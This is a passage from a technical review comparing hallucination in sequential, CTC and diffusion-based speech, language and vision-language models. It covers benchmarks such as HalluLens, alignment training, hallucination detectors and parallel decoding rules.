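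Silence and noise before or after real speech also cause hallucinations. Barański and colleagues added sounds before or after recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly. They detected hallucinations in 0.3 percent of the files with one second of added sound and in 44.5 percent with thirty seconds. Beam search raised the rate from 19.5 percent with one candidate to 28.2 percent with five, and Wang and Sennrich had found that it also made hallucination worse in translation.

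The best single remedy for word errors was a separate program that removed stretches without speech before Whisper received the audio. On a new set of such recordings, it reduced the word error rate from 104.8 to 8.0 percent. (The rate can exceed 100 percent because inserted words count as errors.)

### Two ways to count the same hallucinations

Most recordings that people transcribe do contain speech, and here the advantage of parallel models is much less clear. Atwany and colleagues compared Whisper and other sequential systems with two encoder-only models, wav2vec2 and HuBERT, which have no decoder to write text token by token. Besides the hallucination error rate, they report its ratio to the word error rate:

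$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of recordings with a hallucination}}{\text{word error rate}}$$

The encoder-only models had the lowest ratios on several datasets, and Atwany and colleagues conclude that these models are less prone to hallucination relative to their overall errors. The ratio divides a percentage of recordings by a percentage of words, so it can exceed one and should not be read as the share of errors that are hallucinations.

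| Recordings | Measure | Whisper-large-v3 | wav2vec2 | HuBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home recordings | rate | 15.8% | 18.6% | 14.3% |
| | ratio | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Conversational speech | rate | 7.9% | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| | ratio | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Meetings (AMI) | rate | 10.1% | 22.7% | 29.5% |
| | ratio | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Adversarial noise | rate | 49.8% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| | ratio | 1.49 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

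On the home recordings, all three models hallucinated about equally often, but the ratios of wav2vec2 and HuBERT were only about half of Whisper's. A finer labelling of the same outputs found mishearings in 72.7 percent of wav2vec2's transcripts and 66.2 percent of HuBERT's, compared with 31.0 percent of Whisper's. The extra mishearings raise the word error rate, which is the ratio's denominator, and so lower the ratio without reducing hallucinations.

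On the adversarial set, which contains noise designed to mislead recognisers, wav2vec2 hallucinated in nearly every recording. It still has a better ratio than Whisper because its word error rate was 100.1 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for Whisper. On the AMI meetings, the encoder-only models have no advantage even by this ratio.

Wav2vec2 had a lower ratio than Whisper-large-v3 on ten of the 13 datasets, but also a higher hallucination rate on ten. The rate matters more to someone who relies on a transcript. The ratio partly reflects the kind of mistakes a design makes, but it also falls when a model gets more words wrong without hallucinating.

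The rates don't isolate the effect of decoding either. Whisper-large-v3 has about five times as many parameters as wav2vec2 or HuBERT and was trained on different data. On a set of accented speech, hallucination rates within the Whisper family ranged from 1.7 to 50.6 percent, with the smallest model having the highest rate. The encoder-only models fell inside that range, at 10.3 and 7.1 percent. Small differences are also uncertain because GPT-4o mini, which assigned the labels, agreed with a human annotator on only 60 percent of a test sample, while two human annotators agreed on 71 percent.

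### The same training data without a decoder

The Open Whisper-style Speech Model (OWSM) project, which reproduces Whisper-style training with public data, provides a closer comparison. In *OWSM-CTC*, Peng, Shakeel and colleagues (2024) trained a parallel model on the same 180,000 hours of audio as the project's sequential model, OWSM v3.1. Both models have about one billion parameters. The parallel model uses self-conditioned CTC, in which middle layers pass draft transcripts to later ones. Its average word error rate on nine English test sets was 7.9 percent, compared with 7.7 for the sequential model, and it ran 3.6 times as fast.

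The parallel model OWSM-CTC did better on long recordings than the sequential OWSM v3.1. Peng and colleagues tested both on 11 talks lasting between 6 and 27 minutes. OWSM-CTC had a word error rate of 5.2 percent, compared with 5.7 percent for OWSM v3.1, and was about 20 times as fast. OWSM v3.1 transcribes up to 30 seconds at a time and predicts timestamps that determine where the next stretch begins, so a wrong timestamp can harm the transcription of what follows. OWSM-CTC cuts the recording into overlapping 30-second pieces and transcribes them in parallel. The error rates include every kind of word error, so they don't show how much of the difference came from invented text.

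Peng and colleagues also gave the models 5, 10 and 20 seconds of random noise. OWSM v3.1 output "thank you" twice and "(Applause)" once. OWSM-CTC output only punctuation marks, which the usual scoring ignores. This agrees with the results on city noises, and the two models make a fairer comparison, but three inputs are far too few to estimate a rate. The test did not include silence.

Two further examples show the sequential model getting stuck in repetition. At the words "he laughed", OWSM v3.1 repeated "ha ha ha" and missed the rest of the sentence, which OWSM-CTC transcribed almost perfectly. In a translation from Spanish, OWSM v3.1 ended with a long string of "rerere".

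OWSM-CTC didn't loop on the Spanish sentence, but it wrote "with learn a national tour that leads them to run the entire country", where the reference was "with her they began a national tour that took them all around the country". The parallel output stays close to the source, but its words don't fit together, as one would expect when a model chooses tokens independently. "Run the entire country" also changes the meaning.

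In translation from four languages into English, the parallel model OWSM-CTC averaged 25.2 BLEU and the sequential model OWSM v3.1 averaged 20.1. Peng and colleagues suggest that one reason is hallucination and accumulating errors in the sequential model, but they did not count how often either occurred.

### A language model that edits in parallel

CTC models hallucinate little on noise, but they often misspell words because they capture little of the structure of language. Adding a large language model could correct the spelling but also bring back plausible guesses that the audio doesn't support.

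NLE, the transcript editor by Dekel and colleagues, limits this risk by starting from a CTC draft. It places an empty slot before, between and after the draft's tokens, so a draft of $N$ tokens becomes a row of $2N+1$ positions. A language model with about one billion parameters takes this row and the audio as input and predicts a token or a blank for every position in parallel. Training slightly rewards copying the draft, so the model tends to keep the draft's tokens, and the number of positions limits how many it can add.

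Dekel and colleagues also trained a sequential baseline with the same audio encoder, language model and data. Across 19 test sets in five languages, the average word error rate was 6.54 percent for NLE, 6.48 percent for the baseline and 7.40 percent for the unedited CTC draft. The baseline inserted the most extra words and NLE the fewest. This difference was especially large for meetings recorded with a distant microphone, where the total error rate was 21.4 percent for NLE and 23.8 percent for the baseline.

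They suggest that the extra insertions may be hallucinations that the baseline produces when the sound is weak. This is plausible, but insertions are an indirect measure of hallucination. A stray "the" counts as an insertion, while an invented phrase that replaces a real one of the same length counts as several substitutions.

NLE also deleted the most words, and some of those deletions removed real speech. In one French audiobook, the reader announced the title and chapter before reading the text. The CTC draft included a garbled version of this announcement, and NLE removed it. Dekel and colleagues attribute the deletion to the training transcripts, which omit such announcements. A model that tends to delete words will insert few, but its transcript may be incomplete.

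The parallel editor, NLE, can also produce words the speaker didn't say. When a speaker said "both are extremely important", the CTC draft began "i ar h extremely important", and NLE changed this to the fluent but incorrect "these are extremely important". Align-Refine carries the same risk.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of parallel decoding because NLE receives the CTC draft and the baseline doesn't. When Dekel and colleagues replaced the draft with blanks, NLE performed worse on held-out data. Some of the reduction in invented text may therefore come from having a draft to copy rather than from decoding in parallel.

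### Keeping the place when reading aloud

In speech synthesis the words are given, and a model invents content mainly by repeating words or adding sounds that aren't in the text. FastSpeech, a parallel synthesiser that Yi Ren and colleagues introduced in 2019, prevents this by predicting durations:

1. Predict how many frames of sound each phoneme (a single speech sound) should last.
2. Copy the phoneme's representation that many times.
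3. Generate all the frames in parallel from the resulting row.

This is much like the fertilities in Gu and colleagues' translation model. Each phoneme appears once and in order, so the model can't return to an earlier word, and it can drop a sound only by giving it no frames. On 50 difficult sentences, FastSpeech skipped or repeated no words. Two sequential systems, Tacotron 2 and Transformer TTS, skipped or repeated words in 12 and 17 of the sentences, respectively. FastSpeech still needed a sequential model in training, because it learned its durations from the alignment in that model's attention.

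FastSpeech is both parallel and strictly aligned, and its success could come from either property. Zhou, Turbitt and colleagues (2026), in *AlignDPO*, changed only the alignment. Their synthesiser writes 40 sound tokens per second, one after another. In three of its attention heads, the attention moves through the text almost in order as the speech proceeds. They measured how well a head does this with a version of the CTC objective:

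$$L_{\text{CTC}} = -\frac{1}{L}\log \sum_{\pi} \prod_{t=1}^{T} \tilde{A}_{t,\pi_t}$$

Here $\tilde{A}_{t,j}$ is the attention that speech token $t$ gives to text symbol $j$, after a small allowance for blanks. $T$ is the number of speech tokens and $L$ the number of text symbols. The sum covers every path $\pi$ that moves through the whole text in order, so a low value means the head follows the text.

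Zhou and colleagues added this measure to preference training. The original model produced 20 to 30 spoken versions of each sentence, and a program selected a good one and a bad one. Training then made the good version more likely relative to the bad one. AlignDPO also lowers $L_{\text{CTC}}$ on the good version only, so that the model doesn't learn the bad version's alignment.

| Model | Sentences flagged for hallucination | Severe cases | Word error rate |
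|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.75% | 4.39% | 14.2% |
| Preference training | 15.01% | 1.42% | 7.0% |
| Preference training with alignment | 11.33% | 0.57% | 5.2% |

The alignment term reduced the rate from 15.0 to 11.3 percent. Most of the improvement over the original model came from preference training without that term, although the program selected the good versions partly by their alignment.

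These rates are rough because they include skipped words and because only about half of the sentences that the automatic detector flagged contained a real error. But human listeners found the same order, with hallucinations in 24, 10 and 5 of about 53 recordings per model.

Stronger alignment did not always help. In another version, Zhou and colleagues applied the alignment term to all the training data with a much larger weight. The model's attention became very sharp but focused on the wrong place, and the detector still flagged 28.61 percent of its sentences.

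Restricting attention to a narrow window during synthesis had equally uneven results. It lowered AlignDPO's rate to 9.63 percent, but raised the rate of a model with overly sharp attention from 15.6 to 61.9 percent. On 500 long and difficult texts, even AlignDPO made severe errors in 29.6 percent of cases, compared with 33.2 percent for preference training alone.

### Does alignment or parallelism do the work?

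AlignDPO shows that better alignment can reduce hallucination in a sequential model. The ParaNet experiments support this, since an attention window removed most of the sequential baseline's errors.

Recognisers can gain from alignment too. Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Speech*, combined a sequential decoder with a CTC model, partly to reduce hallucination. As the decoder builds a transcript $y$ from the audio $x$, each candidate receives a score of the form

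$$\text{score}(y) = \log p_{\text{decoder}}(y \mid x) + \lambda \log p_{\text{CTC}}(y \mid x)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the CTC model. A fluent phrase with no basis in the sound can have a high decoder probability, but its CTC probability will usually be low. On their test set, the word error rate fell from 6.47 to 5.96 percent for an ordinary decoder and from 6.99 to 6.38 percent for one built from a large language model.

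CTC combined with a separate copy of that language model, which had no access to the audio, had an even lower word error rate of 5.84 percent. These rates count all word errors, so they show that CTC evidence makes sequential transcripts more accurate, but they don't measure how many hallucinations it removes.

Parallel decoding may also reduce hallucination because an invented word can't make the next one more likely. This would explain why sequential models fall into loops and OWSM-CTC didn't in the published examples. But parallel decoding isn't enough without a good alignment. Plain one-shot translation models also decode in parallel, and they repeat words far more than sequential ones. Calm-Whisper shows a cause unrelated to parallel decoding or alignment, since retraining three heads on recordings with empty transcripts removed most of the hallucinations on city noises.

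The evidence therefore supports alignment and suitable training data as explanations better than it supports parallelism. A transducer would allow a cleaner test. This type of recogniser moves through the audio and can output a blank at any point, as CTC does, but it bases each token on the ones before it. If a transducer with the same encoder and training data produced as little text from noise as a CTC model, parallel decoding would not be needed to explain the difference between CTC and Whisper. If it produced "thank you" as often as Whisper does, its dependence on earlier text would be the likelier cause. None of these studies makes that comparison.

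## Do diffusion language models hallucinate more than sequential language models?

*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) is the first controlled comparison of diffusion and sequential language models answering factual questions from memory, where no recording or source sentence limits what they can write. When the diffusion models attempted a question, they were wrong more often than the sequential models they were paired with. But the main test barely used parallel decoding, so most of the gap must have another cause.

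### Two matched pairs

Guo and Tan compared LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B, which has a similar architecture and size, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B. The second pair is the closer match, because Dream's developers started from Qwen's weights and retrained them for diffusion. All four are base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. The three tasks come from a benchmark called HalluLens:

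- PreciseWikiQA has 5,000 short factual questions drawn from Wikipedia. The hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model attempted.
- LongWiki has 250 requests for texts of up to 1,024 tokens. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash splits each text into single claims and checks them against Wikipedia. Precision is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, Recall@32 gives credit for the number of supported claims up to 32, and F1@32 combines the two.
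- NonExistentRefusal asks about 2,000 invented species and medicines. The false acceptance rate is the share of replies that treat them as real.

| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B (AR) | LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | Qwen2.5-7B (AR) | Dream-7B (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 85.94% | 95.13% | 89.06% | 92.54% |
| Correct, of all questions | 10.30% | 3.92% | 9.06% | 6.04% |
| Refused, of all questions | 28.72% | 21.40% | 18.12% | 26.96% |
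| Precision | 0.408 | 0.271 | 0.376 | 0.345 |
| Recall@32 | 0.293 | 0.306 | 0.441 | 0.400 |
| F1@32 | 0.306 | 0.272 | 0.387 | 0.340 |
| False acceptance | 73.35% | 87.10% | 94.05% | 98.50% |

LLaDA did better than LLaMA-3 on Recall@32 and refused fewer answerable questions. Its long texts contained slightly more supported claims than LLaMA-3's but also many more unsupported ones, so its precision was much lower.

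The hallucination rate leaves out refusals, and counting them changes the comparison between Dream and Qwen. After subtracting the percentages of refused and correct answers from 100, Dream gave false answers to about 67 percent of all questions and Qwen to about 73 percent. Dream was wrong more often when it answered, but it gave fewer false answers in total. LLaDA did worse than LLaMA-3 on both measures, with false answers to about 75 percent of all questions compared with 61 percent.

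On the invented names, the two sequential models differ by about 21 points, more than either diffusion model differs from its partner.

### What one token per step rules out

Guo and Tan used as many decoding steps as the output had tokens. LLaDA commits a fixed number of tokens at each step, so it wrote exactly one at a time and avoided the errors that come from choosing several tokens independently. Dream's schedule doesn't fix the number, so it could commit several tokens in one step and none in another. In a published example with 1,024 steps, Dream had placed about 13 words after 16 steps and LLaDA about 15, so Dream was not writing faster than LLaDA at that point. Parallel decoding may have worsened Dream's results in the main test, but probably not by much.

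The remaining possible causes are training, the order in which the models fill the blanks, and their inability to revise. Guo and Tan partly blame the inability to revise, since an early error stays in place and later tokens have to fit it. But sequential models can't revise their tokens either, so this restriction can hurt a diffusion model more only if the model also commits words in a riskier order, for instance by fixing the end of a sentence before its middle. Dream does this. After 16 steps in the Teton Range example, it had already committed the word "Park" but still had a stretch of blanks before it.

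LLaDA, however, fills its blanks almost from left to right, with only small local exceptions, so in the main test it was writing nearly as a sequential model does. It still had the larger gap in hallucination rate. Training is the most likely explanation. LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch on their own data, so it may store fewer facts than LLaMA-3. Retraining changed the weights Dream took from Qwen and may have damaged some of the stored knowledge, as Guo and Tan acknowledge. The order of filling could also have contributed.

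On LongWiki, LLaDA's score for factual support (F1@32) stayed at about 0.27 with 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 steps. With 128 steps for 1,024 tokens, LLaDA commits eight tokens at a time, so parallel decoding made almost no difference to this score.

Dream's score rose each time the number of steps doubled. Guo and Tan describe this as continuous refinement, but neither model can revise its tokens after committing them. A simpler explanation is that Dream commits fewer tokens at each step when it has more steps. This result suggests that parallel decoding can make factual errors more common, at least in a model that can fill blanks in any order.

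### Three kinds of broken output

Guo and Tan also had people label 200 hallucinated outputs from the two diffusion models by type of failure. Some outputs showed more than one of the three types, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

| Failure | Example | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature termination | A description of an invented medicine breaks off after "is a to treat otototototototitis" | 18% | 13% |
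| Incomplete denoising | An answer about the crew of a class of boats has an underscored gap where the number should be | 60% | 44% |
| Context intrusion | An answer about a mushroom's common name continues with how to find the area of a triangle | 38% | 58% |

They attribute premature termination to the model filling two stretches of text separately, failing to join them, and ending the text or inserting a separator. In incomplete denoising, which often occurs when the question is about something rare, the model commits a meaningless token far ahead, and the surrounding text degenerates as the model fits it to that token. In context intrusion, the distant token is a common one from another subject, such as a number or a programming keyword, and the model writes text that leads up to it. Dream's freer generation order would make such distant tokens more likely, which fits its higher rate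 of context intrusion.

These explanations come from reading the outputs, not from experiments that changed the suspected cause. Guo and Tan call the failures unique to diffusion, but they did not label the sequential models' outputs the same way. A sequential base model can also drift to another subject after answering a question, and sequential speech models sometimes get stuck repeating syllables.

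The labels also had no category for an ordinary false answer, so the percentages show how common each type of defect is among broken outputs, but not what share of the hallucination rate comes from broken text. An answer with a gap where the number should be makes no false claim, so some of what the study counts as hallucination is incomplete text.

Human annotators agreed with the automatic judge, Gemini, on 87.8 percent of a sample, so the 3.5-point difference between Dream and Qwen is less certain than the 9-point difference between LLaDA and LLaMA-3. The long outputs were also an unusual test, because the models had to fill 1,024 positions as a single block, which their developers had not specifically trained them to do. No task supplied a text to summarise or translate, so the results do not show how faithful these models are to a source.

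### Newer and instruction-tuned models

Guo and Tan tested several models trained to follow instructions, the kind people mostly use. These included two more diffusion models built from sequential ones, Fast-dLLM v2 (from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) and LLaDA2.0-mini (from Ling-mini-2.0).

| Model | Hallucination rate | F1@32 | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct (AR) | 81.15% | 0.430 | 96.30% |
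| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 94.80% | 0.218 | 87.10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (AR) | 86.92% | 0.469 | 79.55% |
| Dream-7B-Instruct | 93.06% | 0.122 | 47.95% |
| Fast-dLLM v2 | 91.19% | 0.408 | 78.60% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 (AR) | 90.58% | 0.429 | 80.20% |
| LLaDA2.0-mini | 89.89% | 0.369 | 39.25% |

On the short questions, LLaDA2.0-mini did about as well as the model it came from. Every diffusion model still had a lower F1@32 than the model it was paired with. On the invented names, every diffusion model did better, although LLaDA's 87.10 percent is identical to the base model's figure and could be a copying error.

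The results on invented names depend heavily on how each model learned to refuse. Dream-7B-Instruct often declined to discuss medicines at all. It also refused or left blank nearly all the LongWiki requests and made only 23 claims, compared with 13,281 for Qwen. LLaDA2.0-mini refused 1,215 of the 2,000 questions about invented names, and 564 of those refusals used the phrase "As of now, there is no". A stock refusal protects the user from an invented description, but researchers would have to ask about both real and invented medicines to find out whether the model can tell them apart.

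LLaDA-8B, Dream-7B and LLaDA2.0-mini all date from 2025. Neither Guo and Tan nor the studies of image-reading models below tested DiffusionGemma or a commercial diffusion model such as Mercury, so their results may not hold for the best current systems.

### Describing what is in a picture

Tests of image-reading models are closer to tests of speech recognition, because the picture shows which claims have support. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, asked six diffusion models and several sequential ones to describe 500 photographs. They counted mentions of objects that were not in the picture and used GPT-4o-mini to find captions with language errors. The last column leaves out captions whose only fault was hitting the length limit.

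| Model | Mentioned objects that are absent | Captions with an absent object | Captions with language errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 (AR) | 12.63% | 27.96% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (AR) | 13.99% | 30.35% | 0.6% |
| LLaVA-Next (AR) | 14.50% | 30.14% | 2.6% |
| Dream-VL | 11.69% | 23.21% | 1.2% |
| LaViDa-Dream | 15.13% | 29.67% | 13.0% |
| LLaDA-V | 15.57% | 30.71% | 8.2% |
| LaViDa-LLaDA | 18.43% | 30.91% | 3.0% |
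| Dimple | 19.59% | 34.49% | 13.8% |
| MMaDA-MixCoT | 19.75% | 39.35% | 1.6% |

Dream-VL, a diffusion model, had the lowest hallucination rate, although its captions were also somewhat shorter than those of the sequential models. Dimple, another diffusion model, did clearly worse than LLaVA-Next, a sequential model trained on the same data, but the two may differ in other ways, such as the network that processes the image.

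Atabuzzaman and Thomas then changed the decoding while keeping the weights fixed. The default was 128 steps for up to 128 tokens, or about one token per step. They compared this with strict left-to-right decoding and, for LaViDa-LLaDA, also with 64 steps.

| Model and decoding | Mentioned objects that are absent | Captions with language errors |
|---|---|---|
| Dimple, default | 19.59% | 13.8% |
| Dimple, left to right | 16.23% | 2.0% |
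| LaViDa-LLaDA, default | 18.43% | 3.0% |
| LaViDa-LLaDA, left to right | 17.50% | 1.2% |
| LaViDa-LLaDA, half the steps | 18.87% | 87.6% |

Committing two tokens per step garbled most of LaViDa-LLaDA's captions but hardly changed how often they mentioned absent objects. Dream-VL's captions also became much less grammatical with half the steps. They mentioned fewer absent objects, but they were also shorter. Counting absent objects misses other mistakes in garbled captions, such as giving a real object the wrong colour or number.

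Atabuzzaman and Thomas conclude that hallucination is largely independent of decoding order and reflects how well training has tied the model's words to the image. This conclusion fits LaViDa-LLaDA well but is too strong for Dimple, because decoding left to right removed about two thirds of Dimple's gap to LLaVA-Next in the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, give further evidence that order matters. In one of their examples, the prompt mentions a golf club, so a diffusion model confidently commits "golf" early and then calls the basketball player in the picture a golfer. Their method runs the model twice at each step, with and without the image. If the likeliest token at position $i$ has probability $c_i^{\text{img}}$ with the image and $c_i^{\text{no}}$ without it, the position gets the score

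$$s_i = \big(c_i^{\text{img}} - c_i^{\text{no}}\big) + \log\frac{c_i^{\text{img}}}{c_i^{\text{no}}}$$

The model fills the highest-scoring positions first, so it fills in words that depend on the picture before words that the prompt alone makes likely. The method changes when the model commits a token at each position, but not which token it ranks highest there in that step.

In captions of up to 64 tokens, the share that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 32.7 to 24.8 percent for LLaDA-V and from 33.3 to 26.1 percent for another diffusion model, Lumina-DiMOO. In a separate test, both models' captions mentioned more of the objects that were in the picture, so they were not just saying less. The second run roughly doubles the decoding time.

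Even with a better order, many errors would remain, because the model often ranks the wrong answer highest from the start. *Before the Token Commits* (Wang, Yue et al., 2026) tested five diffusion models on yes-or-no questions about pictures and recorded which answer each model ranked higher at every step. When a model wrongly answered "yes", it had already ranked "yes" higher with 80 percent of the response still blank in 77 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model. Correct answers also settled early, so settling early does not by itself indicate an error.

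The sequential model Qwen2.5-VL-3B was more accurate overall than all five diffusion models, but it had the same weakness in counting objects and judging how they relate, so these errors are hard to attribute to diffusion. However, the order in which a model generates words can have little effect on one-word answers. In captions, 77.7 percent of hallucinated objects were the model's stable first choice before it wrote them, though typically only two steps before.

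### Finding hallucinations in the decoding steps

A diffusion model's intermediate predictions can also help detect its false answers. *TraceDet* (Chang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes three patterns in the intermediate predictions of LLaDA and Dream. Sometimes the model alternates between the right answer and a wrong one, as when it switched between blood types A and O before settling on the wrong one. Sometimes it tries several wrong answers. Asked which actor starred in the comedy *Life's Too Short*, it moved from "Hugh Mack" to "Tom F." to "Tom Hardy", but the answer is Warwick Davis. In other cases, it keeps one wrong answer throughout. At step 8, it named Philadelphia as the American capital from 1785 to 1790, and it never changed this to the correct answer, New York.

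TraceDet records the entropy of every token's prediction at each step. One small network selects the steps that seem informative, and another uses them to predict whether the final answer is false. If $A$ is the full record, $A_{\text{sub}}$ the selected part and $Y$ the label "false" or "correct", training approximately minimises

$$-I(Y; A_{\text{sub}}) + \beta\, I(A; A_{\text{sub}})$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards keeping steps that help to predict the label. The second penalises keeping everything, and $\beta$ sets the balance.

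Chang and colleagues measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a false answer gets a higher risk score than a correct one, so guessing scores 50 percent. Averaged over three sets of questions, TraceDet scored 72.0 percent on LLaDA and 80.8 percent on Dream, compared with 63.2 and 69.8 percent for the best existing method. Each test set had only 200 questions, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any one set. TraceDet needs only one answer per question, whereas several older methods generate ten and compare them.

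Two later detectors make better use of the same record. *DynHD* (Qian, Tan and colleagues, 2026) removed the filler tokens that pad short answers to a fixed length. It found that uncertainty tends to fall steadily in correct answers but stalls or rises again late in false ones. Its detector compares each answer's uncertainty with the path expected for a correct answer, and it raised the averages to 84.2 percent on LLaDA and 84.3 percent on Dream.

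*TRE* (Weng, Qian and colleagues, 2026) needs no trained detector. It adds up each token's entropy at the moment the model commits it, giving later steps more weight. Late steps are probably informative because the models leave doubtful positions until the end. Atabuzzaman and Thomas found the same tendency in captions, where the models committed hallucinated objects 22 to 26 steps later, on average, than real ones. All three detectors depend on signs of uncertainty, so they are likely to miss an error like "Philadelphia" if the model is confident in it from the start.

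## Can a model choose better which tokens to fix together?

Detectors such as TraceDet check an answer after the model has written it. A diffusion decoder can act earlier, when it chooses which tokens to commit. It can pick positions that depend little on one another, let uncertain positions influence each other first, or use a second model of which words go together. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on mathematics and code, so the results are better evidence about correct answers than about unsupported content.

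### What a confidence threshold guarantees

The most common rule, used by a decoder called Fast-dLLM, commits every token whose probability exceeds a threshold, often 90 percent. If the $k$ chosen tokens have accurate probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, the probability that they are all right together is at least

$$1 - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (1 - p_i)$$

however strongly they depend on one another. Four tokens at 90 percent each are jointly right at least 60 percent of the time, so no other combination can be likelier. For ten tokens at 90 percent the formula gives zero, which guarantees nothing. This is why the rule fails at replacing one of ten names at random. A threshold is therefore safest when it admits a few nearly certain tokens.

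Using a threshold to choose which tokens to fix together does little harm to accuracy on standard tests. Abu Ayoub, Barbara and colleagues (2026) ran LLaDA-8B-Instruct on the GSM8K mathematics problems in *Supportive Token Revealing for Fast Diffusion Language Model Decoding*. The model solved 77.9 percent in 256 passes at one token per pass, and 78.4 percent in about 78 passes with a threshold. With the threshold, Dream's accuracy fell slightly, from 76.4 to 75.2 percent, in 62 passes. Both models did a little better with the threshold on the coding test HumanEval, but the test has only 164 problems, so Dream's gain of 3.7 points amounts to six problems.

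### How much single-token probabilities reveal

A threshold checks each position separately, so it can't detect dependence between positions directly. Asadov and colleagues measured how much of that dependence such rules can still predict. They took blocks of four neighbouring blanks in Wikipedia articles and Python problems, and estimated each block's total correlation for the base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaDA 8B and Dream-Coder 7B.

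One pass of the model gives the entropies of the single tokens. To get the joint entropy, they filled the block one position at a time in random order, recorded the entropy of each prediction before drawing the token, and added up the four values. They averaged this over 64 orders:

$$\hat{C} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} H(y_i \mid c) - \frac{1}{64} \sum_{m=1}^{64} \sum_{t=1}^{4} H\big(y_{\pi_m(t)} \mid c,\, y_{\pi_m(1)}, \dots, y_{\pi_m(t-1)}\big)$$

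Here $c$ is the visible text and $\pi_m$ is the $m$-th order. On artificial tasks with a known answer, the estimate was accurate to within 0.01 bits.

Single-token probabilities also set an upper limit on the dependence, which is the sum of the four entropies minus the largest. For example, four two-way choices at 90 percent confidence can share up to 1.41 bits. In real text, the dependence in a typical block was about half its limit, which made $\hat{C}$ fairly predictable. On three of the four models, the best predictor that used only single-token probabilities had a typical error of 0.74 to 1.17 bits. That is useful for ranking blocks but too coarse to certify one as safe, because the two-city example has only one bit more dependence than two unrelated words.

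The instruction-tuned Dream-Coder was the exception, with errors of 1.62 and 1.84 bits that came mostly from prose. Its predictions depend heavily on the order in which it fills the blanks, so they aren't consistent with a single joint distribution, and $\hat{C}$ no longer measures the penalty for committing the block. For the base versions, $\hat{C}$ ranked blocks well, but on prose and at the open end of a text it was typically 0.4 to 1.1 bits below the directly measured penalty.

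Asadov and colleagues then compared six simple rules. They computed three statistics (the top token's probability, its lead over the second most likely token, and the entropy) in two ways, once at the block's weakest position only and once as an average or sum over the whole block. The whole-block version tracked dependence better in all 24 comparisons. The top token's lead had been by far the best statistic on ParallelBench's list operations, but this advantage disappeared on real text.

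They did not test whether the better rules produce better output. A block with three certain tokens and one very uncertain token has almost no dependence between its tokens, so an averaging rule may accept it. The uncertain token can still be wrong, and checking the least certain position would have caught it.

### Reading dependence from attention

Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *DAPD*, estimate dependence from the model's attention, which the forward pass computes anyway. Their decoder needs no training and repeats four moves:

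1. For every pair of blanks, average the attention in both directions over the last 30 percent of the layers. Link the pair if the result exceeds a low threshold.
2. Rank the blanks by their total attention to and from other blanks, multiplied by the model's confidence.
3. Go down the list and select each blank that has no link to one already selected.
4. Commit the selected tokens and run the model again.

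Filling the most connected blanks first settles the positions that many others depend on, so fewer dependencies remain for later steps. When fewer than half the blanks remain, the decoder switches to a 90 percent threshold.

Kim and colleagues checked the attention signal on a small model trained on nine-symbol sequences, in which some symbols were sums of others. Dependent pairs got higher scores than unrelated pairs about 93 percent of the time. But two unlinked blanks can still depend on each other through a third. Suppose a text should read either "New York, NY" or "Los Angeles, CA", and the graph links the first word to the second and the second to the state. The decoder could then commit "New" and "CA" together, and no second word would fit both. Kim and colleagues assume that such indirect dependence is negligible in natural language, since ruling it out would leave very few tokens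 to commit per step.

One of their experiments comes closer to measuring false content than tests on mathematics or code do. They put five unrelated trivia questions into each of 500 prompts and had LLaDA answer all five in one output.

| Decoding rule | Correct answers | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| One token per step | 52.6% | 256 |
| Confidence threshold (Fast-dLLM) | 52.1% | 124 |
| Confidence and stability (KLASS) | 52.2% | 177 |
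| Limit on entropy (EB-Sampler) | 51.2% | 131 |
| DAPD | 52.1% | 66 |

DAPD worked on all five answers at once, while the other fast methods mostly extended one stretch of text. The test suits DAPD because answers to unrelated questions are nearly independent. Almost half the answers were wrong at every speed, so parallel decoding added few factual errors and better selection removed none. Selection can prevent a bad combination of tokens, but it can't supply a fact the model doesn't have. The score doesn't separate false answers from missing ones or show whether the model added unsupported details.

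On mathematics, coding and instruction-following, DAPD matched or exceeded the accuracy of the other fast methods in fewer steps. It also gave a better balance of quality and speed on most ParallelBench tasks.

### Training a predictor of dependence

Ringel, Ali and Romano (2026), in *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, train a small network for the purpose instead of relying on attention. It predicts how much the distribution at blank $i$ would change, on average, if the model learned the token at blank $j$:

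$$D_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{y_j}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(p(y_i \mid c),\; p(y_i \mid c, y_j)\big)\Big]$$

TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. In the two-city example, knowing that the first word is "New" raises the probability of "York" from 50 to 100 percent and lowers that of "Angeles" from 50 to 0, so $D = 0.5$.

Calculating $D$ exactly would take one more pass per blank. The 26-million-parameter network estimates all the values from Dream's final layer in a single pass. The decoder first selects the leftmost blank. It then adds blanks with more than 90 percent confidence one at a time, always choosing the one that depends least on those already selected, and stops before the accumulated dependence exceeds 0.04. The confidence filter is needed because independent tokens can still be wrong.

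Ringel and colleagues proved that this keeps the parallel distribution within a total variation distance of 0.04 of the sequential one at each step, provided that the values of $D$ are exact and the combined influence of several tokens never exceeds the sum of their separate influences. The second condition failed in fewer than 6 percent of the cases they sampled.

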